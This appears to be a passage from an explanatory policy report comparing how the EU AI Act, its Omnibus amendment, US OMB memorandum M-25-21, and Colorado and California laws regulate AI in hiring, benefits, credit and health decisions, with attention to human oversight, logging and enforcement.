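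The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Commission's draft includes a nearly identical example, in which recruiters can override the ranking. The software company might argue that extracting text from a CV only prepares for the assessment. The draft accepts this argument for a program that merely converts files, but not for one whose results feed into a score. The tool also profiles applicants, so none of the exceptions applies.

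As the provider, the software company has to show that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Providers of most Annex III systems may assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to check the company's work. The main exception is for some biometric systems.

The language model makes this assessment harder. Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the legal requirements into questions for developers. They found that a company building on someone else's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer them. The missing information also affects recruiters, who cannot properly oversee a score or explain it to an applicant if they do not understand it. Older tools that count matching keywords are easier to inspect but worse at recognising that two phrases mean the same thing. The researchers have not yet measured whether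 their questions improve compliance.

The Omnibus partly addresses this problem by requiring the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. Authorities can fine a party that does not comply. A company with 60 employees may still have little say over what a large AI developer puts in the agreement.

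Oversight is weaker than it looks because the recruiter can overrule the ranking of the 20 people on the screen but never opens the other 380 CVs. The recruiter would therefore miss a good candidate who ranks 150th. Reading a random sample of the rejected CVs would help. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly requires this, although the provider's instructions could.

The tool must log its operation automatically, and the chain must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an applicant asks about a rejection after seven months, the chain may already have deleted the record. A useful log would record the model's version, each score and any change the recruiter made, but the Act prescribes detailed contents only for remote biometric identification.

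Suppose the chain finds after ten vacancies that the tool has shortlisted 140 of 2,000 men (7%) but only 60 of 2,000 women (3%), because it marks people down for gaps in employment, including parental leave. The chain has to suspend its use of the tool and inform the provider and the national authority. A breach of EU discrimination law counts as a serious incident, so the provider has to report it within 15 days of learning of it.

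However, the chain had no clear duty to compare the two rates. The Omnibus allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or disability to look for bias, but it expressly does not require them to do so.

The chain has to tell applicants that it is using the tool, so a rejected applicant should already know about it. She can ask the chain to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision to reject her. She can also complain to the national authority, but the Act does not entitle her to compensation. She would need to seek that under national discrimination law.

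If nobody read her CV because she ranked 150th, the SCHUFA ruling probably applies too, and the chain needs one of Article 22's three justifications. Europe's data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but that argument is much weaker with 400.

For breaches of most high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. The chain risks up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €12 million, and the software company risks up to €360,000. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to slightly larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €140 million now risks a maximum of €4.2 million instead of €15 million.

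The chain could face a separate fine of up to €20 million for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's list of finable breaches does not include Article 86, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision depends on national law.

If the chain instead let its recruiter paste CVs into a general chatbot, it could take on more duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes that system's provider, unless the system already counted as high-risk. As the provider, the chain would have to do the testing and documentation that the software company would otherwise have done.

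### Dates, standards and machinery

The duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for systems in the product route will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the Omnibus. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The text in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. The European Parliament (2026) also dates its position to 16 June. The law appeared in the Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

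Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software company had launched its CV tool in November 2027, it could have kept selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Frequent updates may bring many other AI products under the rules sooner, but the exemption gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards.

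The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the Commission has listed in the Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates.

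The first standard, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. The other standards were still in development that month, so a provider could not yet follow a recognised standard for the accuracy of its system or the design of human oversight.

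The Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, logging, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, so an AI forklift like the one Ståhl and Romani imagined should still keep records of what went wrong.

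The list omits Article 26, which would have required the employer using the forklift to assign a trained overseer and monitor the system. Workplace safety law partly covers these duties. Whether workers lose protection depends mostly on how well the Commission writes the new requirements.

### Where the Act asks less than the guidance, and where more

The Act's high-risk duties cover only some high-stakes uses. They cover AI that helps a judge interpret the law, but not a lawyer's use of a chatbot to write a brief, so they would not have prevented the invented citations in *Mata*. They cover pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not the homeowner's claim for storm damage. They probably would not cover the chatbot that gave wrong baby-formula instructions either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies cover more uses in law and insurance.

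The Act does not clearly require proof that human oversight works. Article 9 requires providers to test that a system meets the high-risk requirements, which include effective oversight, so a regulator could argue that providers must measure how many errors reviewers catch. But no article sets a minimum catch rate, and the standard that might explain how to test oversight does not exist yet. Deployers have no explicit duty to test their own reviewers, although reviewers' workload and training affect how well oversight works as much as the system's design does.

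Incident reporting has a similar gap, because Article 73 covers serious incidents but not near misses.

In other ways, the Act is stricter than the guidance. The Scottish Government advises its staff to keep people responsible for decisions, but the Act lets authorities fine an organisation that fails to appoint capable overseers. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which none of the three guidance texts does. Its high-risk duties apply to favourable decisions too, so a public body that uses AI to grant benefits has to log and monitor the system even if it never refuses anyone. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, would let that body skip human review.

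### Critics on both sides

Businesses have mainly complained about cost and uncertainty. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European companies and other groups lobbied for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy for the Commission, also called in 2025 for a pause on the high-risk rules. The legislators accepted part of this argument and acknowledged in the Omnibus that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected". The Omnibus simplifies paperwork for small companies and lets the Commission waive duties that product safety laws already cover.

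The case for a delay is strong where a provider must meet a technical requirement that has no standard yet. The provider might build its testing around one reading of "appropriate accuracy" and have to start again when the standard appears. The case is much weaker for deployers. The Omnibus also postponed their duties to tell job applicants that software ranked them and to put a trained person in charge of the tool, which an employer such as a supermarket can do without a technical standard.

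Other critics think the EU has weakened the Act. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider plans to simplify its digital laws a historic rollback of digital rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies warned that dropping registration for exempt systems would encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not qualify for. Legislators largely heeded this warning.

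They did soften a duty that applies to all AI systems. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training, but not before December 2027.

The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other public watchdogs get evidence. Under the original Act, they could demand documents directly from a provider or deployer. Now they must ask the authority that supervises the AI system, which has to obtain the documents without undue delay. This spares companies duplicate requests, but a discrimination investigation may take longer to begin. Watchdogs can still approach the company themselves if other laws give them that power.

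## What United States rules require

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The federal government has written rules for its own agencies, a few states have written rules for companies, and older laws on discrimination, credit and consumer protection apply whether or not a decision involved AI.

### The rule for federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but to meet minimum safeguards where AI could seriously affect people. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards.

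The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's rights, health or safety, on their access to things like housing, credit, work and government services, or on infrastructure and valuable government property. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

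As under the AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a use. But whether a use is covered depends heavily on the word "principal", which the memorandum does not define. Suppose software gives each benefit claim a fraud score, and investigators open only the top 5%. The score is plainly a principal basis for choosing whom to investigate, but arguably not for stopping payments, because an investigator gathers evidence first. An agency that considers only the decision to stop payments could conclude that it need not test the score, even if most of the people flagged are honest claimants with two jobs.

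For high-impact AI, agencies must adopt seven practices:

1. *Testing before deployment* that reflects real conditions. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model can send it cases and examine the outputs.
2. *An impact assessment*, which somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system must review. An official then signs to accept the risk.
3. *Monitoring* for changes in the system, its data or the way people use it.
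4. *Training* for the system's operators, specific to that system.
5. *Human oversight*, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. *Human review and a chance to appeal* for people whom a decision harms, when appropriate.
7. *A way to give feedback*, where appropriate, for users and the public.

The impact assessment comes closer to an expected-cost comparison than anything in the AI Act, because the agency has to compare the AI's benefits with its existing process and consider the effects of both using AI and not using it. The signature also identifies a person responsible for each use. The memorandum allows for safety mechanisms that have to act before anyone could approve them, which was Bainbridge's point about very fast failures. It does not require agencies to measure how many errors their human reviewers catch.

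If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, though Vought set no maximum for either. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

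These rules remain in force. A December 2025 memorandum on buying language models added contract terms without replacing the seven practices. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a statute, which an executive order cannot amend.

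### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices or stop the uses that fell short. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and read agencies' published lists of AI uses.

| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
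| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
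| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but did not list its uses by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated list and did not reply |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses at all.

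Veterans Affairs did the most. Its high-impact uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. The four withdrawals suggest that the duty to stop had some effect. Still, a completed field does not show that the testing was good, and FedScoop did not audit the answers. NASA's statement did not quite match its own list.

The Department of Homeland Security's silence is more serious than most because the department uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. A false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse because agencies had known the deadline was coming. They had about two years to prepare, since the Biden administration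 had introduced similar practices in March 2024.

Waivers were rare. In the only one FedScoop described, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need a waiver.

### When the user of a system classifies its risk

The reclassifications may well have been right. The two at the Department of Energy were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an office assistant that drafts emails does not need an appeals process. But the same assistant could also summarise the evidence in a disciplinary case, and a list of product names does not show whether anyone uses it that way.

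Agencies classify their own systems, and an agency facing a deadline has a reason to read "principal basis" narrowly, because it can reclassify a system with a memo and avoid months of testing and paperwork. The chief AI officer, who can overrule that reading, also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. There is still a good argument for letting agencies classify their own systems. They know how their staff use them, and a central office that had to approve every classification would soon have a long queue.

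A wrong classification is also hard to discover. If an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, it does not have to run the tests that might show otherwise. The mistake can still come to light if people report the system's errors, but not if the errors go unreported.

The government's own advice on hiring interprets the definition of high-impact AI narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Yet M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for the decision. The office's view makes sense for a tool that flags missing documents, but much less sense for one like the supermarket chain's CV-screening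 tool, whose ranking was practically the only basis for rejecting the applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opened.

It would help to have an outside inspector check a sample of each agency's classifications. If the inspector examined 30 randomly chosen uses that an agency had called low-risk and agreed with every classification, probably fewer than 10% of the agency's low-risk classifications would be wrong. Checking a sample would take far less work than approving each classification in advance, and it would give agencies a reason to record honestly how people use each system.

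### Colorado's law

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

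The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and benefits. Technology falls under the law if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The CV-screening tool would clearly meet this test, which is a lower bar than "principal basis".

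The law also covers simpler software than the federal memorandum or the AI Act does, because its definition requires only personal data and computation. Income averaging like that used in Robodebt would probably meet that definition. However, the law binds those "doing business in Colorado", which may not include a government department.

A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. They cannot demand that the deployer decide without the technology in the first place (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

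Unlike Anthropic's policy, Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not "default to the system output". These requirements cover most of what an effective reviewer needs, but they don't include enough time for the review. The rule against defaulting to the output will be hard to enforce. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals often overrode the AI and still passed on its discrimination.

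The review happens only after the harm, and only if the person asks for it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 300 people a year. If a fifth of them ask for a review and reviewers correct half of those errors, 30 people get their loan and 270 do not. The deployer also only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 50,000 job applicants a year could argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much, so the right may be weakest when a single fault affects the most people.

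The law has large exemptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms automatically comply with it in their insurance business. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration, or to most decisions by hospitals and other bodies covered by the federal health privacy law, so it would do little for the patient with the missed tumour. Tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer are also exempt, so the law may not cover the summary that left out a claimant's medical letter.

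Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, an offender usually gets 60 days to fix the violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The law does more on liability. Victims of discrimination can still sue under existing law, and courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. With limited exceptions, a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a large supplier can't use its standard terms to pass the cost of its own discrimination on to a small employer.

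Businesses say they have too little time to prepare. The attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, with final rules due by 1 January. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The complaint is reasonable where the rules add detail, but weaker for the basic duties, which have been in the statute since May.

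### California's two approaches

California's new rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado has no such general exclusion, according to the law firm ZwillGen, although a company whose staff judge every case independently might argue that the system has no material influence.

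California's approach rewards companies for putting a capable person in charge, but each company decides whether its reviewers qualify, and the rules do not appear to require it to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Where the rules apply, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, which is more than Colorado offers. California's rules cover fewer organisations, mainly businesses with yearly revenue above about $28 million or large amounts of personal data, whereas Colorado's law has no size limit and includes non-profits.

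California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can make that decision. Insurers can still use AI to approve care, for much the same reason that Anthropic exempts favourable decisions from review.

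The law assigns the decision to the right person but sets no minimum time for making it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna said that the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated. California requires insurers to consider each patient's clinical circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, but a regulator would need records of the time spent to prove a violation.

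The coverage law also does not apply to many patients. Large employers often pay for their workers' care themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

### Federal efforts to override state law

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to replace state AI laws with a national policy. It criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name, saying its ban on unequal outcomes might force AI models to give false answers. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but it could not repeal them, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on them.

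In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the state's 2024 AI law violated the company's freedom of speech. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. Mills was probably referring to the 2024 law, which the legislature repealed a month after xAI sued. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* and Zweifel-Keegan, who wrote in late November.

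Federal pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's law without overriding it. It is hard to say how much, because local businesses had been lobbying against the 2024 version since before the governor signed it.

### Compared with the EU

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What the affected person can demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | Providers and deployers, public and private | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities that can impose fines | An explanation of an adverse decision | December 2027 |
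| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The agency itself, which reports to OMB | Human review and an appeal when appropriate, but no new legal right | April 2026 |
| Colorado's law | Developers and deployers doing business in the state | The attorney general | An explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | January 2027 |
| California's coverage law | Health insurers | State insurance regulators | A clinician's decision before a refusal of care | January 2025 |

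The largest difference is that the supermarket chain will have the same duties in every European member state, while in the United States its duties depend on where the applicant lives or where the job is. In a state that imposes no such duties, the chain may be free to use software to reject applicants without telling them, as long as it does not break discrimination law. Credit is an exception, because federal law requires lenders in every state to give reasons for refusing a loan.

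As written, the EU's rules for checking AI systems are stricter than the American ones, but they take effect later. A European authority will be able to demand documents from a provider and fine it, while an American agency mostly answers to itself and to OMB. American agencies had to test their high-impact systems or stop using them 20 months before most of the equivalent European duties begin.

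Unlike the AI Act, Colorado law gives a rejected applicant an explanation without her asking and lets her request a human review. She can request the review even if the first decision was not solely automated, whereas the GDPR grants this right only for solely automated decisions. Deployers in Colorado must also keep their records for three years, compared with at least six months for logs under the AI Act, so the evidence is more likely to still exist if she complains late.

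Vought states that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If a federal agency's AI harms someone and the agency never tested the system, that person cannot sue under the memorandum to force testing, and has to rely on whatever appeal already existed for the benefit, visa or job in question.
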